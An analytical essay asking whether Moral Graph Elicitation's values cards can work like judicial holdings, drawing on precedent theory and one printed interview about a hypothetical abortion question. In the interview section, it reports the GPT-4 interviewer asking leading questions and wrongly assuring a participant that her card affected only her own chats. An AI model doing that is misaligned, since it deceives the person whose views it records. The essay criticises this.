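# Can Values Cards and Moral-Graph Nodes Do the Work of Judicial Reasons?

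## What a written holding does and what a values card contains

Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE) is a method for finding out what a large group of people want an AI system to take into account when it answers hard questions. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, developed the method, and *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes it and reports a trial with 500 Americans. A chatbot interviews each participant about one difficult user message, and a language model then writes a "values card" describing what the participant thinks matters. Participants also judge which cards are wiser than others. The result is a network of cards called the moral graph, and the method's designers hope that developers will train language models on it.

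In one of the trial's messages, an imagined Christian girl who was considering an abortion asked what she should do. A participant replied that she should do what Jesus would want and added, "Don't do it," explaining that life is sacred to God and an abortion would be murder. After the interview, the system produced a card headed "Religious Adherence", with an instruction that ChatGPT help users keep to their religious beliefs. The participant had decided one case and given reasons. How much of that decision does the card preserve? And could whoever answers a later message, from a different girl or about a different choice, follow the card as a court follows a precedent?

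Courts are a natural place to look for a standard. They too decide one dispute at a time, and in common-law countries such as England and the United States they have to provide something, called a holding, that judges can use in the next dispute.

### One holding, and how a later court got around it

A verdict here means the judgment on a single case, such as who wins in court or how the AI should respond to one user message. In *Balfour v Balfour* (1919), a husband who worked in Ceylon had orally promised his wife £30 a month while she stayed in England for her health. The couple drifted apart, she sued for the money, and the English Court of Appeal gave its verdict for the husband. The holding (or *ratio decidendi*) is the part of a court's reasoning on which the outcome depends and which later courts must follow. In *Balfour*, the holding was roughly that courts presume spouses who make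 a domestic arrangement do not intend a contract, unless the evidence shows otherwise.

Half a century later, Mr Merritt left his wife for another woman. He signed an agreement to pay her £40 a month and eventually to transfer their house to her, provided that she kept up the mortgage payments. She did, but he refused to transfer the house. In *Merritt v Merritt* (1970), the Court of Appeal found for the wife. As in *Balfour*, a wife was suing on her husband's promise, but the Merritts had already separated when they made their agreement, and they had put it in writing. A court distinguishes a precedent when it declines to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. *Balfour* remained good law for couples who live together on good terms.

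Lord Denning, one of the judges, said that matters are altogether different when spouses are "separated, or about to separate". The Merritts had already separated, so on a strict reading his words about couples who are only about to separate are an *obiter dictum*, a remark on which the outcome did not depend. A judge who later hears such a couple's case may find the remark persuasive but has no duty to follow it.

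### Five jobs of a holding

Lawyers have no agreed list of a holding's functions, but five matter for a comparison with values cards. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* helps distinguish them. A trustee wrongly gives away property that he holds for a beneficiary. The recipient paid nothing for it, but she acted in good faith and didn't know about the breach of trust. The beneficiary sues to get the property back and wins.

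A holding ties the outcome to particular facts. The beneficiary wins because the recipient received trust property, the transfer was in breach of trust, and the recipient gave nothing in return. Each of these is a factor, a fact that counts in favour of one side. The jurist Arthur Goodhart located the binding part of a case in its "material facts". Lücke defends a version of that theory in which the facts are the actual facts of the precedent, which later courts extend by analogy, and "material" means important for justifying the decision. But a recipient who paid nothing also paid less than a reasonable price, and less than the trustee could have got on the open market. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there is no coherent way to choose among these descriptions without the court's own account of its ruling. So the facts have to come with the court's statement of why they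 counted.

A holding also separates what decided the case from what a judge merely said along the way. A consideration is decisive if the verdict would have been different without it. Mrs Merritt might well have lost if she and her husband had been living happily together, so their separation was decisive. She would still have won if Lord Denning had not mentioned couples who are about to separate, so that remark was a dictum. The distinction is less clear in practice. *Analogy & Metaphor* (2011), a bibliographical essay, quotes the legal scholar Neil Duxbury's remark that holding and dicta "often blur into one another", and a dictum that later judges find persuasive can become a holding.

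A holding can also be stated at different levels of generality. In a famous case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that had a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The bottle of ginger beer could be described as a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, or a thing that can injure people if its maker is careless. A holding about articles for human use would be a good deal of help to someone hurt by a faulty kettle, while one about beverages would be no help. The choice among these descriptions fixes the judgment's reach, the set of new cases it settles or guides. Lawyers choose by reading the judgment as a whole, because the court's reasoning usually supports one level better than the others. When it doesn't, the judgment's reach stays vague.

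A holding also binds later courts, even when their judges think it was wrong, until a court distinguishes or overrules it. Only some courts can overrule. Any court may distinguish, but its new ruling must keep the factors of the old one and still support the old result. For example, if a later recipient of trust property also paid nothing, but relied on the gift and used it as security for a loan, a court may let her keep it. The ruling adds a fourth factor to the original three, and the first beneficiary would still have won under this narrower rule. Little in private life works this way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, individuals who come to doubt an earlier decision of their own simply reopen it. A participant who tells a chatbot how to answer one girl is likewise an individual, and has made no commitment about how it should answer the next.

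Philosophers of law disagree about what part of a precedent binds later courts. On one view, it is a rule that the precedent lays down. On another, it is the balance of reasons in that one case, which later courts must treat as correctly struck. On a third, it is the principles that justify the decision. If the third view were right, a record of what mattered to the decision-maker might be most of what anyone needs to keep, and a values card would look rather like a holding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a serious objection to this view. A later court must follow or distinguish a precedent only when the new facts fall within the terms of its holding. Outside those terms, the justification still supports arguments by analogy, but they do not bind. A record of the principles without the ruling would not show where the duty to follow or distinguish ends.

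Finally, a written holding helps explain the result to the person who loses. In the trust case, the recipient could argue that the trustee had good title and the legal power to transfer the property, and that she had behaved honestly. A court that rules against her explains why she must still give the property back, so she and the public can see which of her arguments failed and what defeated them. This explanation comes as much from the reasoning around the holding as from the holding itself, but without it the holding would only tell her what to do.

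Judgments rarely identify their own holdings. A common-law judgment typically has five parts (the facts, the disputed legal question, the reasoning, the ruling on that question, and the result for the parties), and later readers construct the holding from the whole. Even when a court states its holding, later courts need not treat the exact words as binding. It would therefore be unfair to require a values card to contain a perfect rule, but a later reader should be able to work out from the card, and whatever the system stores with it, what a reader of a judgment can work out.

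### What is on a card

In the theory behind the cards, Klingefjord and colleagues draw on research that treats a choice as a series of smaller decisions, in each of which a person keeps or drops an option by some criterion. They use the term "attentional policy" for a criterion that a person pays attention to when making a choice. In their example, someone looking for a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend needs a place that is open and that allows the intimacy the friendship calls for. Being open is only a practical criterion, while the intimacy reflects something the person cherishes. An attentional policy is constitutive, as with the intimacy, when the person regards attending to it as part of living well and not merely as a means.

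On this account, a value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. After the interview, a language model writes a values card that presents one such set under a title and a short summary. The cards are more exact than everyday talk of values. People who all say they value honesty may attend to different things, so "honesty" becomes several cards. On one, the person watches for doubts about a claim that come from the limits of the methods behind it. On another, the person looks for phrasings that the listener will not misread. On a third, the person looks for bodily sensations of openness or constriction while speaking.

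Here is the whole card from the interview about the Christian girl:

| Part of the card | Wording |
|---|---|
| Title | Religious Adherence |
| Summary | ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs. |
| Attentional policy 1 | SITUATIONS where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions |
| Attentional policy 2 | FEELINGS of loyalty and blessing when adhering to religious principles |
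| Attentional policy 3 | ACTIONS that align with the user's religious beliefs |
| Attentional policy 4 | CONSEQUENCES of not adhering to religious beliefs |

The card contains much less than the five parts of a judgment. It doesn't mention pregnancy or abortion, and it drops the words "Don't do it". These omissions are deliberate. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier report on the same trial, argues that people will always disagree about exactly how a model should respond, but agree much more about what it should take into account. The method therefore avoids the verdict, which a court has to give. A large part of what has to be tested is whether a later reader can do without it.

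The system interviews people about a user message, called a scenario. A context is a short phrase, generated by a language model, that names a morally relevant aspect of a scenario, such as "when advising someone in distress". After the system merges duplicate values cards, each remaining card is a node in the moral graph. An edge records participants' agreement that one value is wiser than another in a given context. A value is wiser than another in a context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other one there. This can happen because the wiser value makes clear what was important about the other all along. In a scenario about a difficult child, participants agreed that "Igniting Curiosity" is wiser than "Inspiring Discipline" when the issue is motivation.

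Klingefjord and colleagues also give a formal definition. A moral graph is the collection

G = (S, C, U, V, E),

where S stands for the scenarios, C for the contexts, U for the participants ("users"), V for the values and E for the edges. The elicitation process is a function from (S, U) to (C, V, E): scenarios and people go in, and contexts, values and edges come out. No letter stands for what a participant thought the AI should actually answer. The interview transcripts may well contain that answer, as the one about the Christian girl does, but it is not an element of the graph. An edge does not supply it either, since an edge ranks two values and leaves open which reply to the girl either value favours.

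To use the graph, a developer would identify the context of a new message, find the highest-ranking card for that context, and have people or a language model rate possible replies by how well they follow the card. This is the part of MGE most like a later court consulting a precedent.

### The trial

The 500 participants matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three scenarios: the girl's question about abortion, a parent's question about a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer, and a request to describe the weapons the January 6 rioters used. The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and 97% produced a card. After merging, the graph had 85 values and 100 edges. In its earlier report, the Meaning Alignment Institute counted 71 potential edges with enough votes to consider and dropped two of them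 because voters disagreed about the direction. A change in the vote threshold might explain the difference.

In a legal system, a handful of judges decide each of thousands of disputes, whereas the trial had hundreds of people judge three. It can therefore show a lot about how many different considerations people bring to one question, but much less about how a consideration holds up when the facts change.

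### Where the designers bring in the courts

The comparison with courts comes partly from the designers themselves. Klingefjord and colleagues want the people whom an AI system affects to accept the process that shaped it as legitimate. They observe that voting is inclusive but collects little detail, while court opinions are detailed but usually more elitist. In their view, a legitimate process would have to combine the inclusivity of voting with "the articulacy and specificity of court decisions". They also compare auditing a model to reading court decisions. Ideally, a model would give clear reasons for its actions by reference to the values in the graph, "much as court decisions reference case law and legal norms", and a user could trace any response back through those values to the people who supplied them. The Meaning Alignment Institute similarly argues against short lists of principles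 for AI, on the grounds that law has case law and precedent as well as constitutions because many special situations call for special values.

Klingefjord and colleagues are less receptive to proposals that imitate case law directly, such as other researchers' suggestion that developers supplement an AI's written principles with directions for specific cases. They object that this requires someone to decide in advance who the experts are, whereas they want expertise to emerge from the process.

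In *Full-Stack Alignment*, a later paper whose writers include all three MGE authors, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) criticize "values-as-text", the practice of writing values down in ordinary language without any account of what a value is or how values relate to each other. In their example, a student asks an AI system that has been instructed to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers is helpful in one sense and refusing is helpful in another, and the system has to work out what "helpful" means again in every new situation. They think law escapes this criticism because it has interpretive procedures, precedent and the obligations of particular roles built into it. They describe their own preferred approach, "thick models of value", as "even richer" than law, and they count MGE's attentional policies as an example.

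That ranking is a passing remark, and it is hard to accept for values cards on the three features named. A card contains no past decision, so it has no precedent in the legal sense, and it has no roles. Selecting a card by context is arguably an interpretive procedure, though it settles only which card to read, not how to read it. Unlike plain statements of value, cards do have a fixed format and a recorded relation to other cards.

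None of these three works calls a values card a holding, so judging the cards by that standard asks more of them than their designers claimed. But the designers' own analogy invites the comparison. When a court cites an earlier case as its reason, a reader can look the case up and find out who won and on what facts. If a model cited the card "Religious Adherence", the reader would find a title, a sentence and four things to pay attention to.

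## How an interview turns a participant's answer into a values card

The chatbot in the abortion interview opened with two slightly different requests. It wrote "Help us figure out how ChatGPT should respond to questions like this one" above the girl's message and "Say what you think should be considered in the response" below it. A participant could answer the first request with "tell her not to," but could answer the second by listing considerations (the girl's age, her faith, whether she has anyone to talk to) without deciding what ChatGPT should tell her.

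This participant began with a verdict, and an opening message like that is the closest thing to a verdict that MGE collects. Participants never read a finished reply to the girl and say whether it is right, or choose between two replies. Readers can check a court's reasons against the result because the court announces who wins, but a participant who opens with considerations gives no result to check them against.

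### The questions, the filter and the draft

Klingefjord and colleagues built the interviewer on OpenAI's GPT-4 and instructed it to keep asking questions until it could confidently write a value in the card format. Simply asking people for their values doesn't work, they found, because most people answer with goals, norms, rules or slogans. The chatbot therefore has four strategies for getting from such an answer to a list of attentional policies:

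- **Similar choices.** It usually starts here, by asking what the participant pays attention to when choosing by the value they have begun to describe.
- **Underlying good.** If the participant answers with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot can ask what they pay attention to when deciding that the rule is right, and what good thing the rule is there to enable.
- **Personal history.** If the participant can't answer, the chatbot can ask for a story about a time when they lived by the value or a similar one.
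- **Role models.** If no story comes to mind, it can ask about somebody the participant admires for embodying the value, and what that person would pay attention to.

The question about the underlying good stays fairly close to the participant's judgment. The other strategies turn from the girl's situation to other choices, as if someone asked a judge to explain a ruling by describing a different case or a colleague she looks up to. The designers use them because they think people become familiar with a path of attention only by making choices that way, so a rousing speech or social pressure can more easily give someone a slogan than a value. That is plausible for sincere participants, and the designers limit the claim to them. But the answers then describe how the participant chose on some other occasion, which doesn't yet show that the same considerations settled what ChatGPT should tell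 the girl.

Once the chatbot has gathered some attentional policies, it is instructed to check that they are constitutive and not merely instrumental. This check can keep a decisive consideration off the values card. In the designers' restaurant example, suppose the most intimate place in town is closed on Mondays, so the friends, who are meeting on a Monday, go somewhere else. The closing day ruled that restaurant out, but a values card for the choice would list only intimacy.

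Many of the facts that lawyers call factors are like the closing day. In the scenario about the boy who won't do his homework, a participant might want ChatGPT to recommend taking the computer away if he is ten and advise against it if he is seventeen. His age would then be decisive, but hardly anyone regards paying attention to a child's age as part of living well. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the line between intrinsic and instrumental criteria is "a bit vague", so some facts of this kind may get through, although the filter isn't meant to preserve them.

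A separate prompt turns the remaining policies into a card, but the participant may not see it. The system first searches its existing cards for one that expresses the same value. If it finds one, it shows the participant that older card and asks how well the card represents what they care about, so the wording may come from someone else's interview. Under the written criteria, two cards match only if someone following one would have to pay attention to exactly the same things as someone following the other. When the designers asked participants about the merging afterwards, 95% felt that the merged card represented them well. Participants can also ask for changes and, according to Klingefjord and colleagues, keep editing until they are satisfied.

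### One interview from beginning to end

Klingefjord and colleagues print only this participant's interview in full. A language model had rated the participant's first message as the most ideological answer to the abortion question, and they offer the interview as evidence that their method can handle such an opening. This makes it a hard case, but the designers chose it themselves and regard it as a success. A single transcript can establish what the procedure allows, but not how often anything happened in 500 interviews.

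In the opening message, the participant gave reasons about God and also wrote that the baby feels pain and has a soul. A person can hold some of these reasons without the others. Someone with no religion might oppose abortion because of the pain alone, and a devout person might oppose it while doubting that an early fetus feels anything. To find out which reason decided the participant's verdict, the interviewer could have asked whether the answer would change if the baby felt no pain.

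The chatbot summed up the message as a belief that life is sacred and that people should act according to religious teachings, which left out what the participant had said about pain, the soul and murder. It then asked for a personal story. The participant replied with something closer to a legal argument: God forbids killing, people in ancient times had ways to abort babies, and God never exempted babies from the law. The participant had now given a rule and an argument about how far it extends, so the chatbot could naturally have asked what good the rule protects. Instead, it asked again for a difficult decision that faith had guided.

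The participant's story was awkward for this purpose because, in the closest parallel from her own life, she had leaned towards the opposite verdict and her faith had not guided her. She had once thought she was pregnant, while she was in college and already a Christian, and she would have had an abortion because she was "more concerned about myself". She explained that she had since matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice. When the chatbot asked what she attends to in moments of reflection, she mentioned how others would feel. She also recalled that she had been scared and worried and had not considered the full outcome of her actions.

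From this the chatbot concluded that, when she makes decisions, she pays attention to her own fear and worry, to other people's feelings and to full outcomes. It is strange that the chatbot included fear and worry, since she had mentioned them when describing a choice she now thinks she got wrong. She replied that these things would help her if she remembered to look to the Bible for guidance. The chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She answered yes to both, in nearly the same words.

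That exchange is about the closest the transcript comes to an open check for instrumental criteria, but it is a weak one. Someone might consult the Bible because it helps her reach good decisions or because reading it is part of a Christian life, and asking whether it helps doesn't distinguish between these reasons. GPT-4 may have applied the filter while drafting the card without telling the participant, who would then have had no chance to contest it.

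She then saw the card "Religious Adherence". It includes little of what she had said about her own choices. It doesn't mention other people's feelings or the Bible, and it covers the full outcome of her actions at most indirectly, in a line about the consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs. The card also lists feelings of "loyalty and blessing", which she had never mentioned. GPT-4 may have added them, or the system may have matched her to a card from someone else's interview; the transcript doesn't show which.

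She began her reply with "Yes exactly," but added that the user must be a Christian. She explained that Jesus is the only way to the Father, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot answered that the card was specific to her personal values and "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", and asked if she was satisfied with it. She said no, because she could not encourage anyone to follow a false god. The chatbot asked her to think only about ChatGPT's interactions with her. She answered yes, "but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, and the transcript ends there without a revised card.

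| | What the participant told the chatbot | What the card contains |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The girl should not have an abortion. | No verdict, and no mention of abortion |
| Religious reasons | She should do what Jesus would want. Life is sacred to God, and the commandment against killing has no exception for babies. | A general aim of helping users adhere to their religious beliefs |
| Reasons about the baby | It feels pain and has a soul, so abortion is murder. | Nothing |
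| Limit on reach | Only Christians (stated in three replies, one of them a flat "No") | No limit to any religion |

The missing limit changes the substance of the participant's answer. The participant's reason for telling the girl to follow Jesus was that Christianity is true. The card replaces this with the idea that people should follow whatever religion they have. The two may lead to similar replies for a Christian user, but they conflict for a Muslim user. Summarising *Merritt v Merritt* as a rule that courts enforce promises between spouses would be the same kind of mistake. The summary fits the Merritts' case, but under that rule Mrs Balfour would also have won, and she lost.

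The card is also too narrow. The participant put her limit on the card, and she never limited "Don't do it" to Christians. If a girl with no religion asked the same question, ChatGPT could not help her adhere to religious beliefs, but the claims about pain and a soul would apply equally to her pregnancy.

The chatbot also misled the participant by wrongly telling her that the card concerned only her own conversations. It had opened by asking how ChatGPT should respond to questions like the girl's, and the Meaning Alignment Institute describes its goal as one fine-tuned model that works across ideological groups and cultures. After the chatbot's reassurance, the participant let the card go forward, and it entered the moral graph in a branch about religiosity, where participants ranked another value above it.

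### Why the verdict and its limits drop out

Apart from the objection that the chatbot dismissed, the interview did roughly what its designers intended. The Meaning Alignment Institute calls rules and slogans "ideological commitments" and treats them as signs of an underlying value. It suggests that someone who says "Talk to the local religious leader" may think the girl should have wise mentors, and that someone who says "Her body, her choice" may be acknowledging that people have to live with the decisions they make. On this view, the conversation starts with the rule, but the card should record the value behind it.

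The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a 2023 post that described the design under its earlier name, gives more drastic examples. A participant who starts with "white supremacy" may end up with a card about protecting their community, and one who starts with "making the suckers pay" may end up with a card about taking agency over their situation. Hardly anyone would want an AI system to preserve the original views, and the method is supposed to remove them, along with collective goals. According to the post, the language model's wording makes it easier for people with different ideologies to embrace the same card. A clause restricting "Religious Adherence" to Christians would have made that harder.

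The designers' measure of ideology has a similar bias against verdicts. Their rating prompt counts a message as ideological if it echoes political slogans while ignoring the specifics of the question, makes strong normative judgments about other people's lives, or aims to persuade the reader. Most judicial opinions would meet the last two criteria. Any firm answer to the girl is a normative judgment about someone else's life, so a participant who does what the chatbot asks in its opening sentence risks a high ideology score. The rating was only a research measure and did not change anyone's card, but it shows what kinds of answers the designers hoped participants would move beyond during the interview.

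For a court, the facts and the ruling limit what the stated reason can mean. In MGE, the participant's rule is evidence about a value, and the system can discard the rule once it has the value. This matters more because the value is not always the reason for the rule. The Institute admits in a footnote that "there is not always an underlying value beneath a rule", and that in such cases the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the user. Klingefjord and colleagues also note that people may adopt an ideology through peer pressure, or because of a value quite different from the ideology's professed aims, such as having a shared cause with others.

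A participant might oppose abortion because everyone at church does, and also care a great deal about being gentle with frightened people. A good interviewer might draw out the gentleness, and a card about it would be accurate and perhaps very useful to a chatbot that has to answer the girl. But the card would have nothing to do with why the participant said no. The card format has no place to record whether a value was the reason for the participant's answer or just something else they care about, so a later reader could not tell which it was.

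Some verdicts probably lose less than others when they are turned into values cards. For the girl's message, Klingefjord and colleagues translate the rule "Pro-choice" into the question of whether ChatGPT can encourage her to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda. That is close to the reason many people have for being pro-choice. They translate the corresponding rule on the right, following the word of the religious leader, into helping her find people with more wisdom and life experience. Both translations are about how to treat the person who is asking. A belief that the baby has a soul is about someone else, so it is less obvious how to turn it into a way of attending to the user.

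Edelman, Klingefjord and Lowe might reply that values cards aren't meant to do this. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman and colleagues object that preference rankings show what people choose but not why. A ranking can't represent, for instance, that someone values honesty because it enables trust. Values cards are supposed to supply that reason. But while a judicial holding ties a decision to its reasons, the method used in the abortion interview kept a version of the participant's reason and discarded the choice, which made it hard to check whether the two belonged together.

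### What the designers gain, and what participants endorsed

There is a good case for converting answers into values cards. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that it leads from divisive slogans to something "more personal and relatable". A model trained on the opening messages would have to choose between "abortion is murder" and "her body, her choice", and half the country would regard the choice as partisan. Also, a judge has to decide who gets the money, but a chatbot can help a frightened girl think about her faith without ruling on abortion. If far more people can accept the system as a result, leaving the rulings out is a reasonable sacrifice.

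The designers also have evidence that participants didn't feel cheated: 89.1% felt well represented by the process. The completion rate is weaker evidence. The 97% who reached a card included people who began with slogans such as "Abortion is murder", but an interview can reach a card while the participant is still objecting to it, as the printed transcript illustrates.

Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether ideological participants were less content, because they thought strongly ideological people might see the process as a dishonest attempt to convert them to another cause. They used the rating prompt to sort opening messages into three groups (not ideological, slightly ideological and very ideological) and compared each group's average answer to the survey question "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you ..." Agreement was high and did not vary with how ideological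 the opening message was. The Meaning Alignment Institute adds that Republicans endorsed their values even more strongly than Democrats did. This suggests that the interview does not leave conservatives in general feeling misrepresented, even if the format suits some of their reasons badly.

The survey can't confirm that a card states the reason for a verdict. Its question covers the values people voted for as well as the ones they submitted, so a high score may not be about the card. The question also asks whether the values express what the participant cares about, and people care about many things that did not decide a particular case, including some that pointed the other way. A judge in *Balfour* might well have agreed that he cared about husbands keeping their promises, but the husband still won. To confirm a reason, a participant would have to say that the answer would have been different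 without that consideration. Even then the participant could be mistaken, since people don't always know their own reasons.

As far as anyone can tell, the participant in the transcript was sincere when she said "Yes exactly." She did care about adhering to religious beliefs, provided that they were Christian. If the survey had asked her whether the card expressed what she cared about, she could honestly have agreed, and the researchers could not have seen her objection in the number.

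Endorsement is also weaker evidence when the interviewer has suggested the answer. The Meaning Alignment Institute saw this risk early. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* warns, under the heading "Leading the Witness", that the chatbot could inspire people with cards that "don't represent their true position", or plant false values that serve whoever runs the system. The Institute's *Our Tech* is more confident, stating that the chatbot double-checks that it isn't "incepting values in people's minds" or finding a value that merely sounds good. In the printed interview, the chatbot asked whether the Bible gave the participant confidence and alignment with her values, a question a lawyer would object to as leading. She agreed, and the card followed. When she did resist, the chatbot defended its draft, so if this was the double-check, it failed.

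A better test would show participants rival cards. This participant, for example, might have preferred one about protecting the unborn or one about following Jesus. A reader commenting on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a post announcing the work on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the team had data on how its results change when the process changes. The published trial compares MGE with a method in which participants vote on short statements, but it does not compare versions of the interview. High endorsement of one card therefore doesn't show whether participants would have endorsed a card with the opposite emphasis just as much.

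The Institute cautions that participants evaluated only the process and had not used a model trained on the graph. It expects satisfaction to fall once the graph has consequences that some of them dislike. It planned to generate replies from the cards and ask people whether the replies represented their values as they had meant them. Participants would then see something like a verdict for the first time. The Christian participant would presumably have rejected a reply in which ChatGPT, based on her card, encouraged a Buddhist to keep to Buddhism.

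Research on other systems gives a further reason not to rely on people's approval of a machine's account of their values. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) studied 20 people who had texted a chatbot for a month and then judged what an AI system had inferred about them. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values, although the system's predictions of their answers to a standard values questionnaire matched the real answers only moderately. It tended to overestimate how much they valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Unlike in this study, people in MGE explicitly discuss what matters to them, but the endorsement figures still don't show whether their cards describe them accurately.

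*Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) proposes a way to measure that gap. People play role-playing games that pose moral dilemmas, and a language model helps write a profile of each player's moral outlook. The researchers then give the same players new dilemmas and treat how accurately the profile predicts their decisions as a sign of its quality. MGE could use this test. Someone who had read only the "Religious Adherence" card would predict that its author wants ChatGPT to help a Muslim girl follow Islam, but the author had already told the chatbot that she does not want this.

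## What a list of things to attend to leaves undecided

The "Religious Adherence" card misdescribed the participant it came from. Even if a better interview had given her a card she could endorse word for word, a developer would still need to know which replies to the girl or to a later user the card supports and which it counts against. It helps to know first how much a stated reason can settle, which legal theorists have worked out in some detail.

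### What a stated reason adds to a verdict

On one view of precedent, later courts must treat a past court's weighing of reasons as correct. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond proposed a theory of this kind, which the philosopher John Horty developed into a formal account called the reason model. In *A factor based definition of precedential constraint*, Horty and Bench-Capon (2012) build the account from factors and require later decisions to be consistent with how earlier courts weighed the reasons. Horty's later book (2025) examines how precedents can constrain courts and still leave them free to deal with new situations.

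The model represents a case as ⟨X, r, s⟩, where X is the set of factors present in the dispute, r is the rule the court states, and s is the side that wins. Each factor favours one side. A rule has the form "these factors, therefore s". The factors it names are its reason, and they must all be in X and favour s.

By deciding the case, the court ranks reasons. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, gives a definition that comes to this, where U and V are sets of factors:

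U < V if U contains only factors from X that favour the losing side, and V is a reason for s that includes every factor the rule names.

The rule's reason therefore outranks the opposing reasons before the court, both individually and combined. A later decision is permissible if adding it to the earlier cases does not produce two reasons that each outrank the other.

Suppose a panel had to decide whether ChatGPT should advise the parent of the ten-year-old who won't do his homework to limit the boy's computer time (s). MGE has no panel that rules on such questions. The boy has not done his homework (a) and is sleeping badly (b), which both favour a limit. He is also teaching himself to program (x) and most of his friends are online (y), which both count against one. The panel decides for the limit and states the rule "a, therefore s", meaning that ChatGPT should advise a limit because the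 boy hasn't done his homework. The panel has now ranked {a} above each of {x}, {y} and {x, y}.

Then another parent writes in. This boy also hasn't done his homework and is learning to program, but he sleeps well and his friends live next door, so the facts are {a, x}. If the panel advised against a limit because of the programming, it would rank {x} above {a}, which contradicts its earlier ranking of {a} above {x}. So it must advise a limit again, even though one of the facts that favoured a limit last time is missing.

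If the panel had announced its verdict on the original boy without giving a rule, Horty's result model would apply. As Mullins describes it, a past case settles a new one only if the new facts are at least as strong for the side that won. Every factor that favoured the winner has to be present again, and the new case can't contain any opposing factor that the old one lacked. The boy who sleeps well fails this test, so the panel could decide his case either way.

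The table shows what the panel's decision would settle in later cases. In each case, the factors in the left-hand column favour a limit, and x, y or both count against it.

| Factors for a limit | Rule: "a, therefore s" | Rule: "a and b, therefore s" | No stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | Limit | Limit | Limit |
| a only | Limit | Open | Open |
| b only | Open | Open | Open |

The four factors can combine in nine ways that put at least one on each side. A bare verdict settles three of these, as does the rule that names both homework and sleep, while the rule that names only homework settles six. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) accordingly treats the result model as a special case of the reason model, in which the reason includes every factor on the winning side and all of them count as equally decisive. A verdict settles more combinations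 when the court names only some of the factors in the winner's favour and declares them sufficient.

The panel can also depart from its rule. Suppose a third boy hasn't done his homework and is learning to program, but his parents have separated and he uses the computer to talk to his father (z). The original decision never ranked a against z, so the panel may distinguish it and advise against a limit because of z, or because of z and x together, but not because of x alone. If it advises a limit anyway, it adds the ranking of a above z to the precedent. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty argues that courts are best thought of as building up a shared ranking of reasons piecemeal, rather than as creating and modifying rules.

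Unlike the panel, real courts sometimes avoid a precedent by rereading it. The panel would be doing the same if it announced that its original decision had depended on homework and sleep together. Mullins gives the example of an old English doctrine that made an employee who injured a fellow employee liable, but not their employer. The House of Lords avoided it by confining the earlier cases to employees engaged in the same enterprise or activity. If later courts may do this without limit, they can keep adding facts to a rule until it covers no more than the bare verdict did, and Mullins proves that the reason model then collapses into the result model. He defends the model with qualifications, classifying such rereading as a constrained form of overruling and looking for practical limits on it.

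The extra reach may also depend on facts being simply present or absent. Broughton (2025) reports in *Weakening the Plaintiff's Case Without Strengthening the Defendant's* that the reason model is stricter than the result model in that setting, but that the two become indistinguishable in the more complex "dimensional" setting, where facts can vary by degree. The number of hours a boy spends at his computer is such a fact. So it would be a mistake to fault a values card merely because it doesn't extend a verdict as far as the homework rule does. But even when later courts have confined a precedent to its facts, they must reach the same result if the new facts are at least as strong.

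### "Igniting Curiosity" under the same test

The best-known card from the parenting scenario is probably "Igniting Curiosity", which Klingefjord and colleagues use to illustrate how the graph works. According to its summary, ChatGPT should try to spark genuine curiosity in the user and help them do the same for others. The rest of the card is three attentional policies. ChatGPT should look for moments when the user's eyes light up, signs that the user is really curious, and chances to steer the user towards whatever they are passionate about.

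The user here is the parent. On a literal reading of the card, ChatGPT should watch for interest in the parent's eyes, which it can't see. The summary's words about others cover the boy, so a charitable reader will apply the policies to him too.

ChatGPT might give either of two replies. In one, it advises the parent to limit the computer to an hour a day, after homework, and to spend the free afternoons trying things with the boy, such as a telescope or a workshop, while watching for what excites him. In the other, it advises the parent not to restrict the computer for now, because the boy is already interested in it, and to ask him to show what he does on it and look for schoolwork that connects with it. Both replies attend to moments of interest, signs of curiosity and ways of guiding the boy towards his passions, but they give opposite advice on the question the panel had to decide.

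The card rules out some replies. If ChatGPT told the parent to confiscate the computer and punish the boy until he obeyed, it would be ignoring all three policies, and a reader could fairly object that the reply did not follow the card. But the card does not settle whether to limit the computer or leave it alone.

To get from the card to a verdict, a reader would have to take several steps that a court has already taken in its judgment. An attentional policy names a kind of thing to look for, so the reader first has to find an instance of it. Perhaps the boy stays up late modifying a computer game, which is surely a sign of genuine curiosity. The reader then has to decide which reply this fact favours. It may favour leaving the computer alone, since the boy is learning there without being made to. Or it may favour a limit, since a game that absorbs him all day leaves no time to become curious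 about anything else. The boy's late-night work becomes a factor in the lawyer's sense only when the reader has made that choice, and the reader still has to weigh it against the other factors.

The policies do point towards a good, since anyone reading the card can tell that curiosity is good and that ChatGPT should encourage it. But two people can agree on that and still disagree about which advice would encourage curiosity. The reason model, by contrast, starts by assigning every factor to one of the two sides, and nobody can write a case as ⟨X, r, s⟩ until that is done.

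The reader also can't work out a direction from what is missing. Even if the boy's late-night programming counts against a limit, a lack of curiosity about anything wouldn't necessarily favour one. Mullins shows why such reversals are unsafe. In a dispute over trade secrets, a defendant's bribe to one of the plaintiff's employees counts for the plaintiff, but the absence of a bribe doesn't count for the defendant.

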